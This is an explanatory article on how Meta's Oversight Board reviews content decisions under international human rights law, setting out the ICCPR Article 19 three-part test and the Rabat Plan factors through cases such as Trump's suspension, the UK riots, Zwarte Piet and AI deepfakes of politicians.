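# The Oversight Board's use of international human rights law as its standard of review

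## What the Board reviews and which rules it applies

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta (called Facebook until October 2021) created the Board and funds it through a trust. The Board began work in the autumn of 2020. In its full rulings, it asks whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules and their enforcement satisfy international human rights law, chiefly Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which protects freedom of expression. States wrote the ICCPR to bind states, and the textual basis for applying it to a company is rather thin. It consists of one sentence in the Board's founding Charter and a human rights policy that Meta adopted a few months after the Board began work.

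### Cases, rulings and recommendations

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board for a review, whether that user posted the content or reported it. Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which requests to take, and under its February 2023 Charter (Oversight Board, 2023) it aims to select cases with the most potential to guide later decisions. It may not take a case in which its ruling could lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. At first users could challenge only removals, but since April 2021 they have also been able to challenge decisions to leave content up. The Board decides very few cases compared with the volume of posts, twelve to sixteen a year according to Helfer and Land (2023) in *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*.

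The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, which must promptly restore or remove the content unless doing so could break the law. Meta must also assess whether it can feasibly do the same with identical posts in a parallel context. The Board adds policy recommendations to nearly every ruling, and these are not binding. Meta must consider them and respond publicly, within 60 days according to Helfer and Land, or within 30 according to Meta's *Our Commitments and Work*. A policy advisory opinion, which is advice on a general Meta policy given at the company's request, is not binding either. According to the Board's home page in September 2026, the Board had made more than 250 recommendations, and Meta had implemented or was implementing 60% of them (Oversight Board, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*, 2024).

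The Board draws on three sets of norms: Meta's Community Standards, Meta's values and human rights norms. The Community Standards are Meta's published rules on what users may post. The values, listed at the head of those rules, are voice, authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. Meta calls voice paramount but may limit it for the sake of the other four. Meta can rewrite its Community Standards and values through ordinary corporate decisions, but amending the Charter, which refers to human rights norms, requires a majority of the trustees, a majority of the Board and Meta's agreement. Helfer and Land count this stability among the main advantages of having human rights in the Charter.

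### How human rights norms entered the Charter

Facebook's first plan for the Board's decisions did not include human rights norms. Under its *Draft Charter* (2019), published that January, the Board would decide cases based on the Community Standards and a set of values, "concepts like voice, safety, equity, dignity, equality and privacy". *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (Harris, 2019) reports that Facebook then held six workshops and 22 roundtables on the draft, with more than 650 people from 88 countries.

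According to Facebook's *Oversight Board Consultation Report* (2019), somebody at the vast majority of those meetings proposed that the Board base its work on international human rights standards, often advising against creating new standards from scratch. The civil society groups ARTICLE 19, Access Now and Global Partners Digital publicly called for this. So did the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council. The Rapporteur argued that Article 19 of the ICCPR offered the Board a set of tools and a common vocabulary. Ranking Digital Rights (2019) contrasted the draft with Facebook's earlier promise, as a member of the Global Network Initiative, to respect its users' freedom of expression and privacy.

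Others doubted that human rights law would settle anything. They said it is spread over many treaties, which states and tribunals interpret differently. Some feared a bias towards the Global North. One workshop participant asked whether anyone had seen a country governed by human rights alone.

Facebook had meanwhile commissioned a review from BSR, an organisation that advises companies on human rights. Allison-Hope, Lee and Lovatt (2019), in *Human Rights Review*, asked for much more than the Charter ended up containing. They drafted a clause committing the Board to the whole International Bill of Human Rights, which consists of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the ICCPR and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. For relevant cases, they added other conventions, including those on racial discrimination, torture and children's rights. They wanted this breadth because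 a decision about a post can affect any right, including the rights of people who never use Facebook but suffer from violence that a post incites. They also drafted a bylaw requiring any restriction on expression to be necessary, proportionate, legitimate and non-discriminatory. Because these principles presuppose a state that restricts speech by law, they suggested that the Board treat the Community Standards as the "law", which it does in its rulings.

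The final Charter of September 2019 addresses the matter in one sentence, which requires the Board, when reviewing a decision, to pay "particular attention" to how removing content affects speech, "in light of human rights norms protecting free expression". The February 2023 Charter keeps that sentence word for word. The sentence is narrower than the BSR draft because it covers removals but not decisions to keep a post up, and it mentions norms that protect expression but not equality, privacy or personal security. The main question in the same section is still whether Meta's decision was consistent with Meta's policies and values.

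Facebook's reason for adding the sentence is not entirely clear. A table in its *Capturing Feedback* (2019) compares the draft with the final text and lists the sentence in a row about precedent, with an explanation that deals only with precedent. Years later, Meta's *Oversight Board Human Rights Review* said BSR's work had "substantially informed" the company's approach to human rights in the Charter and Bylaws (the Board's operating rules). That is plausible, but BSR was still finishing its review when the Charter came out, and feedback from the consultation had favored the same approach for months.

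The Board's members read the Charter's sentence broadly. On the day Facebook announced the first members, in 2020, the four co-chairs wrote in the New York Times that they were committed to free expression "within the framework of international norms of human rights", according to Just Security's *Facebook’s Oversight Board*. Helfer and Land found that the Board has since applied the rights to privacy, health and an effective remedy, and the bans on racial and gender discrimination, none of which the sentence mentions.

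### A treaty for states and a responsibility for companies

The ICCPR is a 1966 treaty that binds the states that have joined it. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information and ideas "of all kinds", across borders and in any medium (quoted in UCI Law, 2020). A state may restrict expression if it meets the three-part test of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. To interpret these terms, the Board relies heavily on General Comment No. 34, a 2011 commentary by the Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the treaty.

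Meta is not a party to the ICCPR. The treaty is connected to the company through the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They say that states have a duty to protect human rights and companies have a responsibility to respect them. The state's duty is based on treaties, while the company's responsibility is a standard of expected conduct. A company should find out what harm it may do to people's rights, prevent or reduce that harm, and account for it openly, a process called human rights due diligence. It should also help provide a remedy when harm occurs. Principle 12 extends the responsibility to all internationally recognised rights, at a minimum those in the International Bill of Human Rights. This includes the ICCPR, which therefore serves as a list of what companies should respect. Facebook made the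 same distinction between states and companies when it launched its human rights policy, stating in *Facebook’s Commitment to Human Rights* (Opinio Juris, 2021) that companies are not states and have no treaty obligation to protect rights.

Meta's *Corporate Human Rights Policy*, which dates from March 2021, commits the company to respecting human rights "as set out in" the UN Guiding Principles. The copy on Meta's website in August 2026 still has the wording of the October 2022 version. The fuller text in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) names the ICCPR. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg’s updated recipe for Meta* argues that the company's conduct has since moved backward.

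In its earliest rulings, the Board had to invoke the UN Guiding Principles as a voluntary framework for business in general. The policy gave it a firmer basis from the spring of 2021, because it could then cite a promise by Meta itself. In a ruling on hateful expression, the Board acknowledged that the ICCPR does not create obligations for Meta as it does for states, and that its analysis rests on Meta's commitment to the UN Guiding Principles. Scholars dispute whether those principles require a company to put its own speech rules through the Article 19 test. The dispute does not change the practical effect of the Board's rulings on individual posts, because Meta has agreed to carry them out whatever their reasoning.

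### How much deference Meta gets

Lawyers use "standard of review" to mean either the norms that a reviewing body applies or how far it defers to the decision under review. The Board could apply Article 19 in every case and still have to choose how far to defer to Meta. It could accept Meta's view of what Article 19 permits unless that view were plainly wrong, or it could decide the question afresh, which lawyers call *de novo* review.

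Neither the Charter nor the Bylaws specifies how much the Board should defer to Meta. Helfer and Land observe that the treaties behind international human rights courts and committees also leave the question of deference open, and that those bodies settled it themselves. They generally interpret treaties for themselves but give governments more room on domestic law, local conditions and some choices between competing rights. The European Court of Human Rights calls this room the margin of appreciation.

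Helfer and Land argue from this comparison that the Board owes Meta no deference on the meaning of human rights law. Meta has no special expertise in that law, and the Board could hardly hold Meta to account while relying on Meta's reading of it. They think it is a closer question whether the Board should defer to Meta on the meaning of Meta's own rules. Because Meta may rewrite those rules, it arguably also has the lesser power to interpret them. Some deference might therefore be due where Meta has a general interpretation that is based on experience with a type of speech, applies it consistently and has considered its drawbacks. They see less reason to defer to a front-line moderator's decision on a single post. The argument from lesser power can be answered from the Charter, however, because Article 1 expressly lists interpreting the Community Standards in light of Meta's values among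 the Board's powers.

The Oversight Board's panel disagreed about deference in *Protest in India against France*, decided in February 2021. In late October 2020, a user posted a meme in a Facebook group for Indian Muslims. It showed a character from a Turkish television series with a sheathed sword, and a Hindi caption saying that the sword should come out if a *kafir*, a non-believer, spoke against the Prophet. The post also included hashtags calling President Macron of France the devil and urging a boycott of French products. Two users reported the post, and Meta left it up. Then one of Meta's "trusted partners", outside organisations that supply local knowledge, warned that it could contribute to violence. Meta's local policy team agreed, and Meta removed the post as a veiled threat. Meta referred the case to the Board because it found the decision hard.

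All the panel members thought that a veiled threat can only be judged in context. Meta had cited religious tension around the Charlie Hebdo trials in France and an election in the Indian state of Bihar. The majority checked this against the Board's research, which found no reports of violence at the Indian protests against Macron and no religious violence during the Bihar election. The majority did not find Meta's account compelling and ordered the post restored. The minority commended Meta's process, which had drawn on a partner's assessment and on regional and linguistic experts, and "would defer" to Meta's finding of an unacceptable risk.

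The panel disagreed about how likely the post was to lead to violence, and the argument for fresh review is weaker for forecasts like this than for questions of law. Helfer and Land side with the majority, arguing that the Board can study context closely in the few cases it takes and that Meta has a limited understanding of what posts do in the world. But the minority's central point was that Meta had consulted people who knew the region. The same uncertainty remained in December 2022, when another panel split over whether hashtags on a video of a church attack in Nigeria mocked the victims. The majority again appears to have given Meta's judgment no weight.

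### When the sources conflict

In most rulings up to 2023 the Community Standards, the values and human rights law pointed the same way. They came apart in the Oversight Board's *Pro-Navalny protests in Russia*, of May 2021. On 24 January that year a Facebook user in Russia posted about the previous day's protests in support of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A critic commented that the Moscow protesters were schoolchildren, mentally "slow" and "shamelessly used". Other users objected. One of them, who claimed to be elderly and to have marched in Saint Petersburg, ended a reply by calling the critic a "cowardly bot". The critic reported the comment and Meta took it down. Under its Bullying and Harassment rule a private adult could have a "negative character claim" removed by reporting it in person, and "cowardly" was such a claim. ("Bot", in Meta's view, was not.)

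The Board first found the removal consistent with the Community Standards, because the critic was a private individual and "cowardly" could be read as a negative character claim. But it then found that the removal conflicted with Meta's values, because political speech is central to the value of voice and the likely harm was minor to someone who had joined a heated argument and insulted others in it.

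The removal also failed under Article 19. The Board accepted that the rule had a legitimate aim, protecting the rights of others. But the rule did not distinguish bullying from harassment and left its key terms undefined, and removing the comment was disproportionate when the critic could have blocked or muted its author. Meta had told the Board that it balances speech against harm when it drafts a rule, so moderators need to look only at the reported item. The Board saw this approach as the problem, because enforcing a rule against a single word, without considering the conversation or the state of free expression in Russia, will lead to the removal of legitimate political speech.

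Human rights law prevailed over the Community Standards, and the comment was restored. The founding documents do not rank the sources, but the Board has since written in an annual report, which Helfer and Land quote, that it will "prioritize human rights" in such a conflict. The Navalny ruling is weaker authority for that priority than it may seem, because Meta's values also favoured the comment and the Charter expressly makes consistency with those values a test of Meta's decisions. The Board could therefore have reached the same result without giving human rights law priority. The harder case would be one in which the Community Standards and Meta's values both supported removal and only Article 19 weighed against it.

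The ruling also did not change the rule. The Board recommended that Meta define its terms, separate bullying from harassment, and require an assessment of the social and political context before removing a negative character claim against a private adult. Meta had to respond to these recommendations but could decline them. Until Meta rewrote the rule, a moderator who removed other content for calling someone "cowardly" in a political argument could still be applying the Community Standards correctly.

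## The three-part test: legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality

The Board objected under Article 19 to the removal of the "cowardly bot" comment on two grounds, vagueness and disproportion, which fall under different parts of the three-part test. The test comes from Article 19(3), which allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction is "provided by law" (legality) and "necessary" for a listed purpose (legitimate aim). The legitimate aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. Necessity includes proportionality. A restriction must pass all three parts. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34 puts the burden of proof on the state, and in the Board's rulings Meta takes the state's place.

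### Legality

According to the General Comment, a law must be accessible to the public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. It may not give those who enforce it unfettered discretion. For Meta, this means users should be able to tell whether a post is allowed before they publish it, and moderators should have enough guidance to tell permitted posts from prohibited ones.

Facebook's rule on dangerous individuals and organisations failed the legality test in *Nazi Quote*, one of the Board's first rulings, in January 2021. A user had posted a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, to the effect that arguments should appeal to emotion and that truth matters less than tactics. The user meant it as a comment on Donald Trump's presidency, and friends who replied seem to have understood it that way. Facebook removed the post as support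 for a dangerous individual. It told the Board that it treats any quotation attributed to such a person as support unless the user adds context showing otherwise. Users could not have known this, because the presumption appeared only in Facebook's internal guidance. The public rule also did not define "support" or list the people it covered. The Board ordered the post restored and recommended that Facebook define its terms and publish the list, or at least examples from it. Facebook added definitions later that year but did not publish the list.

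The Oversight Board was more forgiving of Meta in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first ruling on a permanently disabled account. The Board normally has no authority over account bans, but Meta referred this one as a pilot. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group, argued in its submission that decisions on accounts, like those on posts, should meet the three-part test. The Board upheld the ban and found Meta's rule against violent threats clear enough "as applied to these posts".

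The Board was much less satisfied with Meta's rules on accounts in general. To learn when Meta disables an account, a user must consult two Community Standards and three other pages, which contradict each other. One page says a user may be blocked from posting for 30 days after five strikes (recorded violations), while another says after ten. Meta does not publish all the penalties it can impose on Instagram accounts short of a ban. For the worst safety threats, it disables an account without counting strikes, and its reviewers then weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board called extremely broad. Board member McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, also criticised the unclear distinction between "severe" violations, which lead to strikes, and "egregious" ones, which can get an account disabled at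 once.

None of this changed the outcome, because a bullseye over a journalist's face breaks the rule on any reading. In *Nazi Quote*, whether the user had broken the rule depended on the undefined word. A rule's vagueness therefore seems to help a user before the Board mainly when it affects that user's own post. Because the account case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations for Meta to answer.

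Even when the Board makes recommendations, it is hard to tell what users gain from them. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, objects that the Board seeks formal changes and tracks whether Meta makes them, but not whether they improve people's experience or the exercise of their rights. This objection applies especially to findings on legality, because the usual remedy for a vague rule is more text, and nobody appears to have measured whether users given longer rules break fewer of them or win more appeals. The Board can also call a rule unclear without deciding what speech the rule should allow, which fits Douek's further complaint that the Board avoids the hardest questions.

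In the account ruling, the Board asked Meta to replace its scattered pages with a single accessible one, and suggested that Meta's AI assistants could explain rules to users when they need them. It also warned that too much prescription can lead reviewers into a "robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm.

It has less of an answer on how to measure whether clearer rules help people. It asks companies to report trends in how they disable accounts, but those figures would not show this. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case, many from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them, so people clearly want explanations. But many others said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. A clearer rule would do little for them, because their complaint is that Meta got the facts wrong.

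### Legitimate aim

To assess legitimate aim, the Board asks which of the purposes in Article 19(3) a rule serves. Meta can nearly always name one, because the Human Rights Committee reads "the rights of others" to include human rights in general. In the account ruling, the Board needed only a phrase to identify the aim for each post. For example, the ban on threats protects life and security, and the ban on slurs protects equality and non-discrimination.

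In February 2024, the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up an altered video of President Biden (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden*, 2024). The original footage, from October 2022, showed Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to touch her inappropriately, and a caption called him a paedophile. At the time, Meta's manipulated-media rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. It did not cover this video, which showed an act and had been edited without AI.

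The Board agreed that the rule did not cover the video but found the rule incoherent. Meta had focused on how fakes are made without specifying what harm it wanted to prevent. Preventing people from being misled is not a legitimate aim under Article 19(3), but protecting their right to vote and take part in public affairs can qualify, because it protects the rights of others. If that is the aim, the rule's limits look arbitrary, since a fake can mislead voters whether or not it was made with AI, and whether it shows someone saying something or doing something. It is also impossible to judge whether removal is necessary without knowing what it is meant to achieve.

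The Board recommended that Meta state the harms it wanted to prevent, extend the rule to audio and to faked actions, and label manipulated media that breaks no other rule instead of removing it. In April 2024 Meta announced that it would label a wider range of content and, from July, stop removing media merely because someone had manipulated it. Meta presented the change as a response to the Board. According to The National (2025), Meta said it would remove AI-generated content only if it violated other policies or in the "highest risk scenarios".

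Meta adopted the milder remedy but still describes the harm largely as deception, reserving its more prominent label for content that creates a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter. In its ruling on an AI-generated video about the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the Oversight Board (2026) repeated that misleading output is "not in itself a legitimate reason" to restrict expression.

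### Necessity and proportionality

Under the General Comment, a restriction must be capable of achieving its aim, it must be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and its harm to expression must be proportionate to the interest it protects. The Committee gives particular weight to debate about public and political figures. Short of removing a post, Meta can cover it with a warning screen, label it, show it to fewer people or limit what an account can do.

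In the account ruling, the Board found that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe, partly because earlier sanctions had not changed the user's behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live, and the Board itself doubted that this penalty deters people from breaking the rules in ordinary posts. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations, so there was no evidence from this account that a suspension would have failed. The threats themselves were a better reason for the ban, because the Board considered them credible and likely to incite the account's many followers. The Board still criticised Meta for having no intermediate penalty for egregious violations, and said that a long but temporary suspension might be more proportionate where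 there are mitigating factors.

Warning screens also restrict expression, though less than removal does, and the Board has not always accepted them. A screen hides an image until the viewer chooses to see it, and Meta may also bar users under 18 from viewing it. In *Sudan Graphic Video* (June 2022), the Board upheld a screen over footage of a person with a severe head wound and a detached eye, posted after the 2021 military coup. In *Russian Poem* (November 2022), it objected to a screen over a photograph of a man shot dead in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. A user in Latvia had posted the photograph with a text comparing the Russian army to the Nazis. In *Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (June 2023), the Board upheld a screen over footage of Azerbaijani soldiers pulling injured Armenians from rubble.

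Douek argues that the Board's shallow use of human rights law makes its decisions hard to predict. These three outcomes can look inconsistent because all three posts documented or condemned violence in a conflict or crackdown, where the public interest is high. The Board explains that the images differed in how graphic they were, and the facts largely support this. The man in Bucha lay face down with no visible wounds, while the Sudanese video showed a mutilated face and the Armenian one showed a wounded man crying out in pain. A month after *Russian Poem*, the Board also required a screen over the video of the Nigerian church attack, which showed bloodied bodies.

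The Board has not set out a general threshold for how much distress justifies a warning screen under Article 19. In *Russian Poem* it relied on Meta's internal guidance, which called for clear visual signs of violence. This shows that Meta had misapplied its own guidance, but does not establish a standard under Article 19. In December 2023 the Board accepted a screen over a video of a woman begging for her life as Hamas took her hostage, although the distress came from her terror and not from visible wounds. It objected only to Meta's further step of excluding the video from recommendations. The two outcomes can be reconciled if "graphic" covers visible suffering as well as injury.

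The Oversight Board's summary decision *Graphic Videos From Iran*, published in September 2026, concerned two videos of severely injured and apparently dead people, posted after the crackdown on protests in Iran. Meta had removed both videos, but after the Board raised the cases, it restored them behind warning screens, for adults only. That result fits the earlier rulings, but summary decisions, which are short accounts of errors Meta has already corrected, set no precedent.

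The milder alternative to removing manipulated media is usually a label, which leaves the post visible and informs viewers about its origin. In 2025, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to label manipulated audio of two Iraqi Kurdish politicians that a media outlet had posted less than two weeks before an election. It also recommended that Meta label every copy of the audio and show its labels in each user's chosen language. The Board later agreed that Meta could leave up a manipulated protest video concerning former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, but said the video should have carried a "High-Risk" label. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, Meta's systems had queued the video for fact-checking, but nobody reviewed it because there were too many posts.

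### A worked example: the deepfake of a Scottish councillor

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, decided on 17 September 2026, raises all these questions. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a short video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, apparently made with AI. In it she says that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people do that too. The fake was realistic, though the sound did not quite match her face. The video was part of an album that also contained a photograph of her and other named women at a protest against the far right. Together, the album and video drew more than 5,000 views. The councillor and another person reported the video and appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed it. The other person took the case to the Board.

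In its May notice, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta explained why it had left the video up. It read the sentence at issue as a claim that some refugees, not all or most, are criminals, which its Hateful Conduct rule permits. It also declined to add a label because the video seemed intended as comedy and so was unlikely to deceive the public in an important way. The Board overturned the decision and ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech.

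The difficulty on legality is distinguishing an accusation against some members of a group from one against the whole group. The majority found that the video accused refugees as a whole of serious and predatory sexual crime, while Meta had read the same few words as accusing only some of them. This disagreement suggests that users would struggle to predict the result. It does not prove that the rule is too vague, because the words themselves are ambiguous and even a precise rule has to be applied to ambiguous posts. In its 2025 ruling on posts supporting riots in the UK, the Oversight Board had already asked Meta for clear criteria on when images amount to allegations of serious criminality against a protected group.

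The possible aims depend on the rule. In the account ruling, the Board had said that the Hateful Conduct rule protects the rights of others, including equality and non-discrimination. Refugees' interest in not being branded as rapists fits that aim. Under its misinformation rule, Meta removes falsehoods that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The councillor's reputation is another interest that Article 19(3) recognises. But Meta's bullying rule protects public figures less than private individuals, and the Board agreed that the rule did not require removal here.

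Necessity and proportionality explain why the majority could order removal under one rule and prefer a label under another. Had the video not been hate speech, a majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. A label can warn viewers that the councillor may never have spoken the words, which deals with much of the deception. But viewers would still hear the accusation against refugees, and the harm it does doesn't depend on who is speaking. Removal is easier to justify against that harm because a label would leave it in place.

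The members disagreed on several points:

- One minority did not consider the video hate speech. In its view the target was the politician's supposed opinions and not all or most refugees, and because the video was political speech, the threshold for removal should have been higher.
- On misinformation, another minority thought the "High Risk" label too restrictive and preferred the plainer "AI Info" label.
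- A separate minority would have allowed removal for misinformation, because the harms were grave and Meta in practice applies few AI labels.

The video can target both the councillor and refugees. Its maker was plainly attacking the councillor by attributing an outrageous opinion to her, so the objection to treating the video as hate speech has some merit. But the attack works only if viewers assume the accusation against refugees is true.

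The argument from missing labels is harder to assess. This video had no label, even though two people had reported it, and there were similar failures in the cases from Iraqi Kurdistan and the Philippines. Labeling is milder than removal, but it protects nobody if Meta doesn't do it. Yet if Meta's failure to label justified removing posts, users would lose speech because the company neglected a tool it already had. For misinformation, the majority pressed Meta to improve its labeling. It called for wider use of "High Risk" labels, more measures to slow the spread of deceptive AI content, heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it, and data on when Meta applies labels. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine recommendations across this ruling and another issued the same day, on a deepfake mocking a young Muslim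 campaigner.

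## Incitement, hate speech and the difference between a company and a state

In the councillor case, the Board ordered Meta to remove an accusation against refugees as hate speech. A state could not necessarily ban the same video, because human rights law distinguishes between hateful speech that a state must prohibit, speech it may restrict and speech it must tolerate.

Article 20(2) of the ICCPR obliges states to prohibit by law the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Even these required bans must pass the three-part test in Article 19(3). States may restrict other hateful speech if the restriction passes the same test, but they have no duty to do so. Because the law protects believers rather than their beliefs, states must tolerate speech that is merely offensive, including ridicule of a religion.

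In 2011 and 2012 the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) held expert workshops on incitement in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok, Santiago and Rabat. According to OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), the experts saw many states leave real incitement unpunished and use vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. They therefore wanted a high threshold for incitement, with criminal penalties only as a last resort. They adopted their conclusions in October 2012 as the Rabat Plan of Action.

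### The Rabat Plan and the suspension of Donald Trump

The Rabat Plan lists six factors for judging whether speech amounts to criminal incitement. Under the *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary of the Plan, a statement must satisfy all six to count as a crime. The Board uses the same factors to review the decisions of a company, which cannot imprison anyone. It considered each factor in *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR*, its May 2021 ruling on Donald Trump's suspension.

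On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol to stop the counting of electoral votes, Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home but also said the election had been stolen and told them, "We love you. You're very special." Less than two hours later he posted a statement about "great patriots" that ended "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed both posts under its rule against praising people engaged in violence and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely, and two weeks later it referred the case to the Board.

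The Board agreed that both posts broke the rule. It then used the six factors to decide whether suspending the accounts was necessary and proportionate.

| Factor | What a court should consider under the Rabat Plan | What the Board found about Trump's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | Trump had spent weeks promoting an unfounded claim of a stolen election, and the riot was still going on |
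| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | The presidency gave his words force, and followers might think they could act with impunity |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; negligence and recklessness are not enough | The Board could not settle what he intended, but he "likely knew or should have known" of the risk |
| Content and form | How provocative and direct the speech was, its style and its arguments | The posts praised the rioters and repeated the claim of fraud, though they also called for peace |
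| Extent | The size of the audience, the medium and the frequency | He had at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram, and news media spread his posts further |
| Likelihood and imminence | Whether the speech had a reasonable probability of causing action against the target group, by a fairly direct route | Violence was under way and members of Congress were in danger |

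The Board concluded that Facebook was right to restrict the accounts on 6 and 7 January. Five of the factors clearly support this, but the finding on intent would not be enough for a criminal conviction. A person who "should have known" of a risk is negligent, and the Rabat Plan excludes negligence. The posts were also about an election, while Article 20(2) is about national, racial or religious hatred. A minority of the Board came closer to that subject. It wanted to consider Trump's earlier posts about the "China Virus" and his warning during the 2020 racial justice protests that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". The majority did not comment on those posts.

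The Board treated the six factors as a general guide to how dangerous speech is and did not require all six to be present. The threshold is so high partly because a criminal court can send people to prison, so this looser use is defensible when the penalty is the loss of an account. The Board did not give this reason when it applied the factors.

The indefinite penalty was mainly a problem of legality. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently. Its rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension, and it had no criteria for ending one. The Board accepted that Facebook needs some discretion in an emergency, but not that it may leave a user in uncertainty indefinitely. Unlimited discretion could let the company silence harmless speech elsewhere in the world or delay acting against dangerous speech. The Board refused to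 choose a penalty itself and gave Facebook six months to choose one, based on the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm.

The evidence on necessity was incomplete because Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including questions about whether the platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible. The Board said this made it difficult to judge whether milder measures, taken earlier, might have been sufficient. The missing answers seriously weaken any account of Facebook's part in the months before the riot, but they matter less to whether Facebook should have acted while the riot was happening.

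### The UK riots

The Board used the six factors again in the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), published that April. In July 2024 a British teenager murdered three girls at a dance workshop in Southport. False rumours that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker helped set off a week of riots. The ruling covers three Facebook posts from that week:

- A text post called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" lived.
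- An image, probably made with AI, showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men. It gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle and the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough".
- Another image, also probably made with AI, showed four Muslim men chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament. One man held a knife, and a plane was flying towards Big Ben. The caption included the words "Wake up".

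Meta's automated systems left all three posts up. After the Board selected the cases, Meta removed the text post but defended the two images, and the Board ordered it to remove those as well. Meta argued that the picture of the giant contained no threat or target. Digital Speech Lab's *Oversight Board Public Comment Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2024) had called this implausible, because during violent riots a meeting place and that hashtag amount to an invitation. The Board reasoned similarly and agreed that the image's AI origin was irrelevant to the harm, though it expected AI tools to make such images more common.

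The Board dealt with the factors much more briefly than in the Trump ruling. It merged speaker, intent and extent into the single point that, in such severe disorder, even people without influence can post something that goes viral and does great harm. That point has no bearing on what the users intended, and it substitutes a post's potential reach for its actual reach, which was fewer than 1,000 views for the picture of the giant.

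The text post is a very clear case of incitement, because it called for burning buildings during a wave of arson. The toddler image is a harder case. The Oversight Board found that it broke Meta's rule on hateful conduct because it portrayed Muslims in general as criminals and terrorists, and Digital Speech Lab had also argued for removing it as hate speech or misinformation. Yet when the Board assessed imminence, it wrote that each of the posts "directly calls for or encourages violence", and the image does not directly call for violence. The Board also made a better argument, that a dehumanising picture of Muslims can encourage people to join anti-Muslim riots that have already begun.

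### Speech that Meta may remove but a state may not ban

The Board has also let Meta remove posts that contain no incitement. It first did so in *Armenians in Azerbaijan*, in January 2021. A user had posted historical photographs of churches in Baku, claimed that Armenians had built the city and referred to Azerbaijanis by a demeaning slur. The Board upheld the removal, partly because the two countries were in an armed conflict. In the same ruling, quoted by Douek, the Board called clarifying Meta's obligations the "principal task facing this Board".

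The clearest departure from the standard for states came three months later, in the Oversight Board's decision in *Depiction of Zwarte Piet*. Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, is the servant of Sinterklaas in a Dutch children's festival, and white people traditionally play him in blackface. In December 2020 a user in the Netherlands posted a 17-second video of a child meeting Sinterklaas and two people dressed as Zwarte Piet, with the caption "happy child!" Facebook removed it under a ban on blackface that it had introduced that August. The Board acknowledged that a state could not impose a general ban on blackface and that this post would be protected from state restriction, but a majority still upheld the removal.

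The majority's main reason was cumulative harm. One family video may hurt nobody, but if Facebook allows such caricatures to accumulate, they create a degrading environment for Black people in which others are more likely to tolerate violence and discrimination. The majority cited the UN committee against racial discrimination, which had connected Zwarte Piet to structural racism, and the Dutch Ombudsman for Children, who had found that the figure can contribute to the bullying and exclusion of Black children. Some children were reportedly afraid to go to school during the festival. The majority thought that labels and warning screens would not help, because the images would still accumulate, and that Facebook could not realistically examine the intent behind each post at its scale. The user could still share a version of the festival without blackface.

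A minority thought the removal failed the test of necessity and proportionality. It saw no precise causal link between this video and the harm Facebook wanted to prevent, and considered the rule too broad because it also covered posts that were not meant to cause harm and did not cause any. It also argued that a rule based on cumulative harm is hard to distinguish from one that protects people from offence, which is not a legitimate aim. The minority worried that Facebook would distort or even replace the continuing Dutch debate about Zwarte Piet.

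The minority's point about causation is strong. Much of the majority's evidence was about the tradition as Black people encounter it in Dutch streets and schools, and it is hard to say how much Facebook posts add to the harm. But requiring proof of harm for each post would rule out any response to harm that builds up gradually. The majority answered the point about offence with evidence of objective harm from several independent bodies. The need for such evidence limits the idea of cumulative harm, provided that the Board insists on it every time.

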